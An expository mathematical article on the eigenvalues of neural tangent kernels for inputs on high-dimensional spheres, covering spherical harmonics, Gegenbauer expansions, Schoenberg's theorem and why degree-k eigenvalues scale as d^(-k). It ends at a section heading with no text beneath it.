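# Eigenvalues of neural tangent kernels on high-dimensional spheres, and which polynomial degrees these kernels can learn

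## Wide networks as kernels that depend only on the angle between inputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent trains the network by changing the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most steeply reduces the error on a set of examples. The output depends nonlinearly on the weights, which generally makes training hard to analyse. It becomes tractable when every hidden layer contains a very large number of neurons. If such a wide network starts from random weights of a suitable size, it behaves during training like kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts the value at a new input from a fixed measure of its similarity to the training inputs. For wide networks, that measure is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

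The kernel reduces the question of what the network will learn from n examples to a question about the eigenvalues of one function. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, each eigenfunction's eigenvalue depends only on its polynomial degree. The eigenvalue for degree k is of order d^(−k), about d^k/k! independent functions share it, and a general function of that degree takes about d^k examples to learn. In 100 dimensions there are about 5,000 independent functions of degree two and about 170,000 of degree three, so the number of examples needed rises steeply with degree.

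### Linearising a two-layer network

Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x; θ) = (1/√m) Σ_i a_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩/√d)

Here x is an input with d coordinates, w_i holds the d weights into neuron i, a_i is the weight from that neuron to the output, and θ stands for all the weights together. The activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function of one variable, for example the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). Its argument ⟨w_i, x⟩/√d is the neuron's pre-activation. All the weights start as independent standard Gaussian numbers. Near this starting point θ_0, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

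f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ⟨θ − θ_0, ∇_θ f(x; θ_0)⟩.

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though still nonlinear in x. Fitting it is therefore linear regression, where the features of x are the network's derivatives with respect to its weights at initialization. These derivatives are σ(⟨w_i, x⟩/√d)/√m for each output weight a_i and a_i σ′(⟨w_i, x⟩/√d) x/√(md) for each hidden weight vector w_i.

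Suppose now that gradient descent with very small steps reduces half the mean squared error over n examples (x_j, y_j), and write s for training time. Each weight moves in proportion to its own derivative. By the chain rule, the output at any input x then moves as

df(x)/ds = −(1/n) Σ_j K(x, x_j) (f(x_j) − y_j), with K(x, x′) = ⟨∇_θ f(x), ∇_θ f(x′)⟩.

An error at example x_j therefore shifts the output at x by an amount proportional to K(x, x_j), and this K is the NTK. For the two-layer network it is an average over m neurons. As m grows, the law of large numbers turns the average into an expectation over a single Gaussian vector w:

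K(x, x′) = E[σ(z)σ(z′)] + (⟨x, x′⟩/d) E[σ′(z)σ′(z′)], where z = ⟨w, x⟩/√d and z′ = ⟨w, x′⟩/√d.

### When the kernel stays fixed

That formula describes the kernel at the start of training, but the derivatives used to compute it change with the weights. Jacot and colleagues studied fully connected networks of any depth, in the limit where the hidden widths go to infinity one after another. They proved that the random NTK at initialisation converges to a deterministic kernel if σ is Lipschitz (its slope is bounded). They also proved that the kernel stays at that limit over any fixed training time if σ also has a bounded second derivative and the total size of the training signal stays bounded, as it does for squared error. The ReLU has a corner at zero, so the training theorem as stated does not cover it. However, they remark that the smoothness assumption simplifies the proofs and does not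 seem strictly necessary, and their own experiments used ReLU networks.

This works because individual weights barely move. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is of order 1/√m, so each weight moves by order 1/√m, and the resulting change in one neuron's contribution to the output is the product of the two, of order 1/m. Together, the m neurons change the output by order one, which is enough to fit the data. The derivatives are the kernel's features, and each changes by only order 1/m, so summing over neurons gives a change in the kernel of at most order 1/√m.

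Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved a bound of this kind. With equal hidden widths m and a small enough learning rate, the network's outputs stay within order m^(−1/2) of the linearised model's outputs throughout training, and the kernel stays equally close to its starting value. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers for 2^17 steps on 128 handwritten digits. The relative change in the first and last weight matrices fell as 1/√m, and the relative change in the middle ones fell as 1/m. In their experiments, the gap between the network and the linear model grew with the number of examples, though a wider network could offset this. When n grows with d, the width therefore has to grow too, unless it is taken to infinity first.

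This behaviour depends on the scale of the network's output as well as its width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named it lazy training and traced it to that scale. Training is lazy when the loss can fall a long way before the model's derivatives change noticeably. For a two-layer network that multiplies the sum over its m hidden neurons by a prefactor α(m), they showed that training becomes lazy whenever m·α(m) tends to infinity. The prefactor 1/√m meets this condition, but with 1/m even an infinitely wide network can move its weights far enough to learn new features. The NTK describes the lazy limit exactly, but ordinary training may not be close to that limit. When Chizat and colleagues pushed practical convolutional networks for images into the lazy regime, performance got worse, and they thought it unlikely that lazy training explains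 the success of deep learning on hard problems.

### Training only the last layer

If training changes only the output weights a_i and leaves every w_i at its random value, the network is exactly linear in the trained weights at any width. Its kernel in the wide limit is E[σ(z)σ(z′)] alone, the random-feature kernel. This is also called the conjugate kernel or the NNGP ("neural network Gaussian process") kernel, because it is the covariance between the outputs of a wide network at random initialisation. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) say roughly that the random-feature kernel describes a network at initialisation, while the NTK describes it during and after training.

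"NTK" usually means the sum of the random-feature kernel and a term with σ′ that comes from the hidden weights. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, use "neural tangent" only for the hidden-weight part, which has md parameters, compared with m for the output weights.

### Why only the angle matters

Suppose we apply the same rotation R of the d-dimensional input space to both inputs. The pre-activation of a neuron becomes ⟨w, Rx⟩/√d, which equals ⟨Rᵀw, x⟩/√d. Rotating a vector of independent Gaussian weights doesn't change its distribution, so every expectation in the kernel stays the same and K(Rx, Rx′) = K(x, x′). The same argument covers deeper fully connected networks, because they receive the input only through their first layer.

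If two pairs of inputs have the same two lengths and the same angle between them, a rotation or reflection carries one pair onto the other. Neither changes the kernel's value, so the kernel can depend only on the lengths and the angle. On a sphere the lengths are constant, which leaves a dot-product kernel, K(x, x′) = κ(t), where t is the cosine of the angle. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) conclude in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* that there is "hardly anything special about the NTK" of a fully connected network of fixed depth, because much of its high-dimensional behaviour follows from rotation invariance and holds for dot-product kernels generally. The drawback of rotation invariance is that the kernel treats all directions in input space alike, and since the kernel stays fixed, training never makes it favour the directions that matter to the task.

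### The scaled sphere

The sphere of radius √d is a convenient choice. The squares of a point's d coordinates then sum to d, so each coordinate of a uniformly random point has variance one, as it would for standard Gaussian data. In high dimensions, standard Gaussian points lie very close to this sphere.

The radius also keeps the activation in a useful range. With standard Gaussian w, the pre-activation ⟨w, x⟩/√d has variance ‖x‖²/d, which is one. If the inputs had length one instead, the pre-activations would be of order 1/√d, a range over which a smooth activation such as tanh is almost linear. The network would then be nearly linear because of the scale of its inputs, not its architecture.

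On the scaled sphere, t = ⟨x, x′⟩/d. For two independent random inputs, we can rotate the space so that x′ points along the first axis. Then t = x_1/√d, where x_1 is one coordinate of a random point and has variance one, so t has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. For inputs with 784 coordinates, such as MNIST images of handwritten digits, the standard deviation is 1/28, or about 0.036. Random inputs in high dimension are therefore nearly perpendicular, and among n of them, the kernel equals κ(1) between each input and itself and is close to κ(0) for almost every other pair. The kernel's ability to distinguish inputs depends on the shape of κ in a narrow interval around zero.

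Some papers use the unit sphere instead, with inputs u = x/√d and pre-activation ⟨w, u⟩. This pre-activation equals ⟨w, x⟩/√d, and ⟨u, u′⟩ is the same t. Rescaling also maps the uniform distribution on one sphere to the uniform distribution on the other. The two conventions therefore give identical eigenvalues, as long as both write the kernel as the same function κ(t) and average over the uniform probability distribution.

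### The formulas for ReLU networks

For the ReLU both expectations have closed forms. Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked them out before the NTK had a name, as kernels that imitate an infinitely wide layer of neurons. The one with σ′ needs only plane geometry. The derivative of the ReLU is one for positive arguments and zero for negative ones, so E[σ′(z)σ′(z′)] is the probability that a random w lies within 90 degrees of both inputs. Only the part of w in the plane of x and x′ matters, and its direction there is uniform. If the inputs form an angle θ, the favourable directions fill an arc of π − θ out of 2π. A longer integral of the same kind gives E[σ(z)σ(z′)]. Doubling both results, which makes up for the half of the signal that the ReLU discards, yields the arc-cosine kernels:

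κ_0(t) = (π − arccos t)/π

κ_1(t) = (t(π − arccos t) + √(1 − t²))/π

Both equal one at t = 1, so the scale of the signal stays the same from layer to layer. In the network, the doubling corresponds to multiplying each ReLU layer's output by √2.

The kernels of deeper networks follow from these two functions. Write R_ℓ for the random-feature kernel and Θ_ℓ for the NTK of a ReLU network with ℓ layers of weights and no biases. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, state the recursion on the sphere as follows, starting from R_1(t) = Θ_1(t) = t:

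R_ℓ(t) = κ_1(R_{ℓ−1}(t))

Θ_ℓ(t) = Θ_{ℓ−1}(t) · κ_0(R_{ℓ−1}(t)) + R_ℓ(t)

The line for R_ℓ tracks the cosine between two inputs as they pass through the layers, since each layer replaces the cosine c by κ_1(c). In the line for Θ_ℓ, the added R_ℓ is the contribution of the last layer's weights. The product is the contribution of all earlier weights, whose derivatives pass through one more ReLU on the way to the output and so pick up the factor κ_0. With two layers the recursion ends in

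κ(t) = t κ_0(t) + κ_1(t),

the formula that Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, analyse for two-layer networks. It equals 2 for identical inputs, 1/π (about 0.32) for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. With three layers the corresponding values for identical and perpendicular inputs are 3 and about 0.69. Inputs of other lengths only multiply the two-layer kernel by ‖x‖‖x′‖/d, because the ReLU scales with its argument.

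### Kernel ridge regression and eigenvalues

Kernel ridge regression fits a function to n examples by minimising

Σ_j (y_j − f(x_j))² + λ‖f‖²_K.

The norm ‖f‖_K is the length of the shortest weight vector that produces f from the kernel's features, and λ ≥ 0 sets the price of a long one. The minimiser has the closed form

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K_n + λI)⁻¹ y,

where K_n is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs, and y is the vector of answers. As λ goes to zero, the fit passes through every example and has the smallest norm among the functions that do. Jacot and colleagues showed that an infinitely wide network, after unlimited training on squared error, arrives at this λ = 0 solution on average over random starts. A single network adds a random remainder from its initial output, which vanishes at the training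 points. Theoretical work often removes it by assuming that the network starts at zero output.

To see which functions such a fit captures, treat the kernel as an operator that turns one function into another by averaging over the input distribution: (Kf)(x) = E_{x′}[K(x, x′) f(x′)]. An eigenfunction φ_j is a function that the operator merely rescales, Kφ_j = μ_j φ_j, and the factor μ_j is its eigenvalue. Both depend on the input distribution as well as on the kernel. With the eigenfunctions normalised to mean square one, the kernel splits into

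K(x, x′) = Σ_j μ_j φ_j(x) φ_j(x′).

Setting x′ = x and averaging shows that the eigenvalues on the sphere add up to κ(1). For the two-layer ReLU network, this total is 2 in any dimension. The eigenvalues divide it among infinitely many functions, which are the spherical harmonics when the inputs are uniform. The division can be very uneven on real data too. For a batch of 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, the largest belonging to a nearly constant function.

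With many examples, gradient descent shrinks the error along φ_j as exp(−μ_j s), so it learns components with small eigenvalues slowly. A component of size c_j along φ_j adds c_j²/μ_j to the squared norm that ridge regression penalizes, so a fit to few examples barely captures the components with small eigenvalues.

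## The eigenvalue of each degree: spherical harmonics and the Gegenbauer expansion

When inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere, every dot-product kernel has the same eigenfunctions, the spherical harmonics, and a single integral over t gives the eigenvalue of each degree. On most datasets, the eigenfunctions of a kernel have no formula. In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, for example, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) had to compute them numerically for images of handwritten digits.

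### Spherical harmonics

A spherical harmonic of degree k is a polynomial in the d coordinates, viewed as a function on the sphere, with two properties. Each of its terms has degree exactly k, and its Laplacian (the sum of its second derivatives in each coordinate) is zero. The lowest degrees are easy to write down:

- Degree 0: the constants.
- Degree 1: the coordinates x_i.
- Degree 2: the products x_i x_j with i ≠ j, and the differences x_i² − x_j².
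- Degree 3: products such as x_1 x_2 x_3, and x_1³ − 3‖x‖²x_1/(d + 2).

The polynomial x_1² is not harmonic, since its Laplacian is 2. Its average on the scaled sphere is 1, and subtracting this constant part leaves x_1² − 1, which equals the harmonic polynomial x_1² − ‖x‖²/d on the sphere. Similarly, the cubic in the list is x_1³ with its linear part removed, which on the scaled sphere equals x_1³ − 3d x_1/(d + 2).

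Equivalently, the degree-k harmonics are the degree-k polynomials on the sphere that are orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree. Two functions are orthogonal when their product averages to zero over the sphere. Dai and Xu (2013), in *Spherical Harmonics*, prove that harmonics of different degrees k and m are orthogonal using Green's identity, which turns an integral over the sphere's surface into one over its interior. On the unit sphere, the outward derivative of a polynomial whose terms all have degree k is k times the polynomial. Green's identity then shows that (k − m) times the average of the product equals an integral in which every term contains the Laplacian of one of the two harmonics. Both Laplacians are zero, so the average is zero whenever k ≠ m.

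Every square-integrable function on the sphere is a sum of components of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. A polynomial's degree can be a poor guide to the sizes of these components. In 100 dimensions, the linear component of x_1³ accounts for about 61% of its mean square, so a method that captures only linear functions predicts more than half of this cubic.

### Counting the harmonics

A polynomial in d variables whose terms all have degree k has C(d+k−1, k) coefficients, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Dai and Xu show that any such polynomial splits uniquely into a harmonic one and ‖x‖² times a polynomial of degree k − 2. On the sphere ‖x‖² is constant, so the second piece is nothing new: it has degree k − 2 at most. Subtracting the number of coefficients in that piece leaves

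N(d,k) = C(d+k−1, k) − C(d+k−3, k−2),

where the second term is zero for k = 0 and k = 1. For degree two this gives (d − 1)(d + 2)/2, which matches the list above: d(d − 1)/2 products and d − 1 independent differences of squares.

| Degree k | N(10,k) | 10^k/k! | N(100,k) | 100^k/k! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 54 | 50 | 5,049 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 210 | 167 | 171,600 | 166,667 |
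| 4 | 660 | 417 | 4,416,225 | 4,166,667 |

In 100 dimensions, the approximation d^k/k! is within 6% of the exact count for all four degrees. In 10 dimensions, it is 37% too low at degree four, so calculations for small d should use the exact count.

The count also depends slightly on the input distribution. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) reports a test of a Gaussian kernel on Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, with 210 eigenfunctions for k = 2. The sphere in 20 dimensions has 209 harmonics of degree two. Gaussian inputs allow one more quadratic function because they vary in length.

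### Gegenbauer polynomials and the addition theorem

Fix a point e on the sphere and look for a degree-k harmonic whose value at x depends only on the angle between x and e. There is exactly one, up to a constant factor. Scaled to equal one at x = e, it is the Gegenbauer polynomial P_k(t), where t is the cosine of that angle. The first four are

P_0(t) = 1

P_1(t) = t

P_2(t) = (d t² − 1)/(d − 1)

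P_3(t) = ((d + 2)t³ − 3t)/(d − 1)

The last two polynomials come from the earlier examples x_1² − 1 and x_1³ − 3d x_1/(d + 2). If e points along the first axis, then x_1 = √d t, and substituting this into each example and dividing by the value at t = 1 gives the corresponding polynomial.

When x is uniformly random, t has a probability density proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). Harmonics of different degrees are orthogonal on the sphere, so the polynomials P_k are orthogonal on [−1, 1] under this weight. In three dimensions the weight is constant and the P_k are the Legendre polynomials.

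The addition theorem connects P_k to the rest of its degree. Choose N(d,k) harmonics Y_{k,i} of degree k that are orthogonal to one another and have mean square one. Then

Σ_i Y_{k,i}(x) Y_{k,i}(x′) = N(d,k) P_k(t).

For degree one, the Y_{1,i} can be the coordinates, and the theorem reduces to Σ_i x_i x′_i = d t. On a circle, this is the identity cos θ cos θ′ + sin θ sin θ′ = cos(θ − θ′). *Sparse Gaussian Processes with Spherical Harmonic Features* (2020) points out this analogy.

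The proof in Dai and Xu's chapter uses symmetry. The sum on the left stays the same when one orthonormal set of degree-k harmonics is replaced by another. Rotating both inputs has the same effect as such a replacement, because a rotated harmonic is still a harmonic of the same degree, so the sum depends only on the angle between the inputs. As a function of x, the sum is also a degree-k harmonic, so it must be a multiple of P_k(t). Setting x = x′ determines the multiple, because the left side becomes a sum of N(d,k) squares that each average one.

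The same theorem gives the typical size of P_k. Squaring both sides and averaging over x′ leaves N(d,k) on the left, so the average of P_k(t)² over random inputs is 1/N(d,k). In 100 dimensions, P_2(t) is 1 for identical inputs but typically about 0.014 in magnitude for two random inputs.

### One eigenvalue for each degree

Now expand the kernel in these polynomials, writing the coefficients as a_k N(d,k):

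κ(t) = Σ_k a_k N(d,k) P_k(t) = Σ_k a_k Σ_i Y_{k,i}(x) Y_{k,i}(x′).

The second equality is the addition theorem, applied degree by degree. The right-hand side has exactly the form of the kernel's eigenfunction expansion, K(x, x′) = Σ_j μ_j φ_j(x) φ_j(x′). The harmonics are therefore the eigenfunctions, and a_k is the eigenvalue μ_k for all N(d,k) harmonics of degree k. Multiplying the expansion by P_k(t) and averaging over t removes every other degree and leaves μ_k N(d,k) · 1/N(d,k), which gives

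μ_k = c_d ∫ κ(t) P_k(t) (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) dt, with c_d = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d−1)/2)).

The integral runs from −1 to 1. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and c_d makes the weight integrate to one.

This is the content of the Funk–Hecke formula, which dates from the 1910s. It states that for every degree-k harmonic Y,

E_{x′}[κ(t) Y(x′)] = μ_k Y(x).

It holds if the integral of |κ(t)| against the weight is finite, a weak condition given for example in *Separation Results between Fixed-Kernel and Feature-Learning Probability Metrics* (2021). Any continuous kernel meets this condition.

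The formula for μ_k is the same for every harmonic of degree k. For example, x_1x_2 and x_1² − x_2² must have the same eigenvalue, because rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees turns x_1x_2 into (x_1² − x_2²)/2, and neither the kernel nor the uniform distribution changes under rotation.

On a finite sample the equality is only approximate. *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* (Nitanda and Suzuki, 2020) describes the kernel's operator as the limit of the kernel matrix as the number of examples n goes to infinity. When n is much larger than N(d,k), the matrix K_n/n has a cluster of N(d,k) eigenvalues near μ_k. When n is smaller than N(d,k), a full cluster cannot form because the matrix has only n eigenvalues.

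The kernel κ(t) = t² makes a short worked example. Solving the formula for P_2 gives

t² = 1/d + ((d − 1)/d) P_2(t).

So μ_0 = 1/d and μ_2 N(d,2) = (d − 1)/d, which gives μ_2 = 2/(d(d + 2)). All other eigenvalues are zero. In 10 dimensions, μ_0 is 0.1 and μ_2 is about 0.0167. For kernels without such a simple expansion, the integral is easy to evaluate numerically. Bordelon and colleagues did this for ReLU networks of several depths, using a weighted sum over 1,000 values of t.

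### The eigenvalue of a function and the weight of its degree

With the coefficients identified, the expansion of the kernel is

κ(t) = Σ_k μ_k N(d,k) P_k(t).

Every P_k equals one at t = 1, so

κ(1) = Σ_k μ_k N(d,k).

This is the trace identity, which groups the sum of all the eigenvalues by degree. The degree weight μ_k N(d,k) is the amount that degree k contributes to the sum.

A degree can have a large weight and a small eigenvalue. For κ(t) = t² in 10 dimensions, degree two has 90% of the total, but the constant function has an eigenvalue six times that of any quadratic harmonic. Evaluating the integral for the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network without biases, for which κ(1) = 2, gives these values:

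| Degree k | μ_k, d = 10 | Weight, d = 10 | μ_k, d = 100 | Weight, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.0100 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.00857 | 0.463 | 0.0000944 | 0.477 |

Degrees above two have the remaining weight, 0.169 in 10 dimensions and 0.200 in 100. In 100 dimensions, degree two has more weight than the constant function, but the eigenvalue of each quadratic harmonic is about 3,400 times smaller than the constant's. Going from 10 to 100 dimensions barely changes the weight of degree two but divides its eigenvalue by about 90, because that weight is split among many more harmonics.

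How a kernel learns a given target depends on μ_k. With many examples, μ_k sets how fast gradient descent fits a harmonic of degree k, regardless of how many other harmonics have that degree. Canatar and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to derive an approximate formula for how the average test error depends on the number of examples. Under this formula, an eigenfunction with a larger eigenvalue always has a smaller relative error at the same number of noise-free examples. The formula closely matched their experiments on digit and object images.

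The degree weight is the expected mean square of the degree-k component of a random function whose covariance is the kernel. The function's coefficient along each degree-k harmonic has variance μ_k, and the degree weight is the sum of these N(d,k) variances. For the random-feature kernel, the random function is the output of an untrained wide network. Such a network can therefore have a sizeable quadratic component even though each quadratic function is slow to learn.

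### Other normalisations

Papers scale the Gegenbauer polynomials in different ways, and the coefficient in front of each polynomial changes with the scaling. Bordelon and colleagues write Q_k for the polynomial called P_k here. Dai and Xu use the classical C_k^(λ) with λ = (d − 2)/2. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, use polynomials q_k with mean square one, whose argument is √d t instead of t. The conversions for d ≥ 3 are:

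| Polynomial | Value at t = 1 | Coefficient in κ | Coefficient for κ = t², d = 10, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P_k or Q_k | 1 | μ_k N(d,k) | 0.9 |
| C_k^(λ) | C(d+k−3, k) | μ_k (2k + d − 2)/(d − 2) | 0.025 |
| q_k | √N(d,k) | μ_k √N(d,k) | 0.122 |

In the last column's example, the eigenvalue is 0.0167 in every row, so none of the three coefficients is the eigenvalue. Dividing a polynomial by its value at t = 1 converts it to P_k.

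Two other conventions can cause errors. Some papers integrate over the sphere's surface instead of averaging over it, which multiplies every eigenvalue by the surface area. Others use d for the dimension of the surface, so that the sphere lies in d + 1 dimensions. *From Schoenberg coefficients to Schoenberg functions* (Berg and Porcu, 2015) follows this second convention, so a reader has to replace its d by d − 1 to match the formulas above.

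### Schoenberg's theorem

A kernel is positive definite if its matrix K_n has no negative eigenvalues for any finite set of inputs. Every kernel that is an inner product of features, including the NTK, is positive definite. In a 1942 paper, Isaac Schoenberg worked out which functions κ(t) give positive definite kernels on a sphere. Berg and Porcu state two theorems from that paper.

The first concerns a fixed dimension. A continuous κ is positive definite on the sphere in d dimensions exactly when all its coefficients μ_k N(d,k) are non-negative and have a finite sum. One direction follows from the addition theorem. For any inputs x_i and numbers b_i,

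Σ_{i,j} b_i b_j P_k(t_ij) = (1/N(d,k)) Σ_m (Σ_i b_i Y_{k,m}(x_i))²,

where t_ij is the cosine between x_i and x_j. The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so each P_k is positive definite, and so is any sum of them with non-negative coefficients. The theorem is still a practical test. *Isotropic Positive Definite Functions on Spheres* (2026) uses it to carry certain positive definite functions from flat space over to the sphere, by checking the sign of every Gegenbauer coefficient.

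Some degrees may have eigenvalue zero. For d ≥ 3, the kernel matrix is still invertible for every set of distinct inputs if infinitely many even degrees and infinitely many odd degrees have positive eigenvalues. When the matrix is invertible, kernel ridge regression with λ = 0 can fit any set of answers exactly.

Schoenberg's second theorem covers all dimensions at once. A continuous κ is positive definite on the sphere in every dimension exactly when

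κ(t) = Σ_m b_m t^m, with every b_m ≥ 0 and a finite sum Σ_m b_m.

Such a series is positive definite because t is an inner product, and products and sums of positive definite kernels are positive definite. The converse is harder to prove, but the formulas for P_2 and P_3 make it plausible, since these polynomials approach t² and t³ as d grows with t fixed.

A function can pass the test in one dimension and fail it in the next. The Legendre polynomial (3t² − 1)/2 is P_2 in three dimensions, so it is positive definite there. In four dimensions it equals (9/8)P_2(t) − 1/8, and the negative constant rules it out. The NTK of a fixed architecture cannot fail in this way. On the scaled sphere its formula κ(t) is the same for every d, and in every dimension it is an inner product of gradients, so its power series has no negative coefficients. For the two-layer ReLU network the series begins

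κ(t) = 1/π + t + (3/(2π)) t² + …

The coefficients are about 0.318, 1 and 0.477, close to the degree weights in 100 dimensions.

The match is not exact because a power t^m also contributes to lower degrees, as the constant in the expansion of t² showed. The contribution of t^m is positive for degrees m, m − 2, m − 4 and so on, and zero for all other degrees. A kernel that is positive definite in every dimension therefore has μ_k = 0 only if b_k, b_{k+2}, b_{k+4}, … are all zero.

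## Low degrees in high dimension: why the eigenvalue is of order d^(-k)

The power-series coefficients of the two-layer ReLU NTK are close to its degree weights in 100 dimensions and equal to them in the limit of large d. The calculation behind this limit also shows why μ_k is of order d^(−k) for low degrees.

Half of the result needs almost no work. The eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to κ(1), so degree k can have at most κ(1) in total, which its N(d,k) harmonics share equally. Hence

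μ_k ≤ κ(1)/N(d,k) ≈ k! κ(1)/d^k.

The approximation on the right uses N(d,k) = d^k/k! + O(d^(k−1)), as given in *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (2022). The bound rules out eigenvalues larger than order d^(−k), but μ_k could still be much smaller, because the weight of degree k might shrink as d grows. To exclude that, we need to know something about κ.

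A rough estimate shows that the eigenvalue μ_k depends mainly on how κ behaves at perpendicular inputs. The eigenvalue is the average of κ(t)P_k(t) over random pairs of inputs, for which t is typically of order 1/√d. The term b_k t^k in the power series of κ is then of order d^(−k/2). So is P_k(t), since its mean square is 1/N(d,k), and the product of the two is of order d^(−k). Lower powers of t drop out of the average because P_k is orthogonal to them, and higher powers are smaller. The eigenvalue should therefore be a constant times b_k/d^k. The coefficient b_k is the k-th derivative of κ at zero divided by k!, and t is zero when the inputs are perpendicular.

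### The exact derivative formula

Rodrigues' formula makes this estimate exact. It writes the Gegenbauer polynomial, multiplied by its weight, as a k-th derivative. In the normalisation P_k(1) = 1, which Bietti and Bach also use, it reads

P_k(t) (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) = (−1)^k A_k ∂^k (1 − t²)^(k+(d−3)/2), with A_k = Γ((d−1)/2) / (2^k Γ(k+(d−1)/2)),

where ∂ stands for the derivative in t. For k = 1 the constant A_1 is 1/(d − 1), and carrying out the derivative gives back P_1(t) = t.

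Substitute this into the integral for μ_k from the previous section and integrate by parts k times. Each step moves one derivative onto κ and changes the sign, so the k sign changes cancel the factor (−1)^k. Writing κ^(k) for the k-th derivative of κ, we get

μ_k = c_d A_k ∫ κ^(k)(t) (1 − t²)^(k+(d−3)/2) dt.

The new weight (1 − t²)^(k+(d−3)/2) does not integrate to one. Dividing it by its integral turns it into a probability density, and the gamma functions then combine into a simple product:

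μ_k = E[κ^(k)(T)] / (d(d+2)…(d+2k−2)).

The product has k factors and equals one when k = 0. The random variable T has a density proportional to (1 − t²)^(k+(d−3)/2). This is the density of the cosine between two random points on a sphere in d + 2k dimensions, so T has mean zero and variance 1/(d + 2k).

Integration by parts also produces boundary terms at t = ±1. These vanish even for the ReLU NTK, whose derivatives are infinite at t = 1. The power series of an NTK has non-negative coefficients, so Cauchy's estimate bounds the kernel's j-th derivative by j! κ(1)/(1 − |t|)^j. In the boundary terms, the factor multiplying this derivative goes to zero like (1 − |t|)^(j+(d−1)/2), so the product goes to zero like (1 − |t|)^((d−1)/2). The formula therefore holds for ReLU networks too.

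Three simple kernels illustrate it:

- For κ(t) = t, the first derivative is 1, so μ_1 = 1/d. All other eigenvalues are zero.
- For κ(t) = t², the second derivative is 2, so μ_2 = 2/(d(d+2)), and μ_0 = E[T²] = 1/d, both as in the previous section.
- For κ(t) = t³, the third derivative is 6, so μ_3 = 6/(d(d+2)(d+4)). The first derivative is 3t², so μ_1 = 3/(d(d+2)).

The cubic kernel has no linear term, but its degree-1 eigenvalue μ_1 is positive and much larger than its degree-3 eigenvalue μ_3. In 100 dimensions, μ_1 is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ and μ_3 is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁶.

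### The limit of large dimension

As d grows with k fixed, T concentrates at zero and E[κ^(k)(T)] tends to κ^(k)(0). The product in the denominator grows like d^k. Therefore

d^k μ_k → κ^(k)(0), and μ_k N(d,k) → κ^(k)(0)/k! = b_k.

Large values of |T| don't affect this limit. By the bound on the derivatives, κ^(k) grows at most like (1 − |t|)^(−k) near the endpoints, and the probability that T lies in those regions falls exponentially with d.

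Bietti and Bach also observe that one can recover the b_k from the eigenvalues by letting d go to infinity, and they call these coefficients a dimension-free description of the kernel. For a fixed architecture, the b_k do not depend on d, so the power of d in μ_k comes entirely from the number of harmonics that share each degree's weight.

We can also see how good the approximation is at finite d. Expanding κ^(k) in powers of T and averaging each power gives

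μ_k = Σ_q κ^(k+2q)(0) / (2^q q! · d(d+2)…(d+2k+2q−2)), for q = 0, 1, 2, …

This is equivalent to the series that Yang and Salman start from in their proof for the sphere. The q = 0 term gives the d^(−k) law, and each later term is smaller by a further factor of order 1/d. If κ^(k)(0) is zero, the q = 1 term becomes the leading term, and μ_k is about κ^(k+2)(0)/(2d^(k+1)). This is why the linear eigenvalue of the cubic kernel is about 3/d² rather than of order 1/d.

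Replacing the product d(d+2)…(d+2k−2) by d^k is accurate only when k² is small compared with d, so whether a degree counts as "low" depends on the dimension. For k = 4, the product is 1.12 times d^k when d = 100 and 2.7 times d^k when d = 10.

Every term of the series is non-negative, so keeping only the first gives a lower bound. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms*, combine it with the bound from the trace:

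b_k k!/(d(d+2)…(d+2k−2)) ≤ μ_k ≤ κ(1)/N(d,k).

Both bounds are of order d^(−k) whenever b_k is positive. For the quadratic harmonics of the two-layer ReLU NTK in 100 dimensions, the bounds are 9.36 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.96 × 10⁻⁴. The exact eigenvalue is 9.44 × 10⁻⁵, less than 1% above the lower bound.

The law also assumes that κ is the same function in every dimension. This holds for a fully connected network of fixed depth on the scaled sphere, but not for every architecture. In *Eigenspace Restructuring*, Xiao (2021) applies the same derivative argument to convolutional networks, where the kernel's derivatives at zero can also shrink as powers of d, in which case the exponent depends on more than the degree.

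### Yang and Salman's theorem

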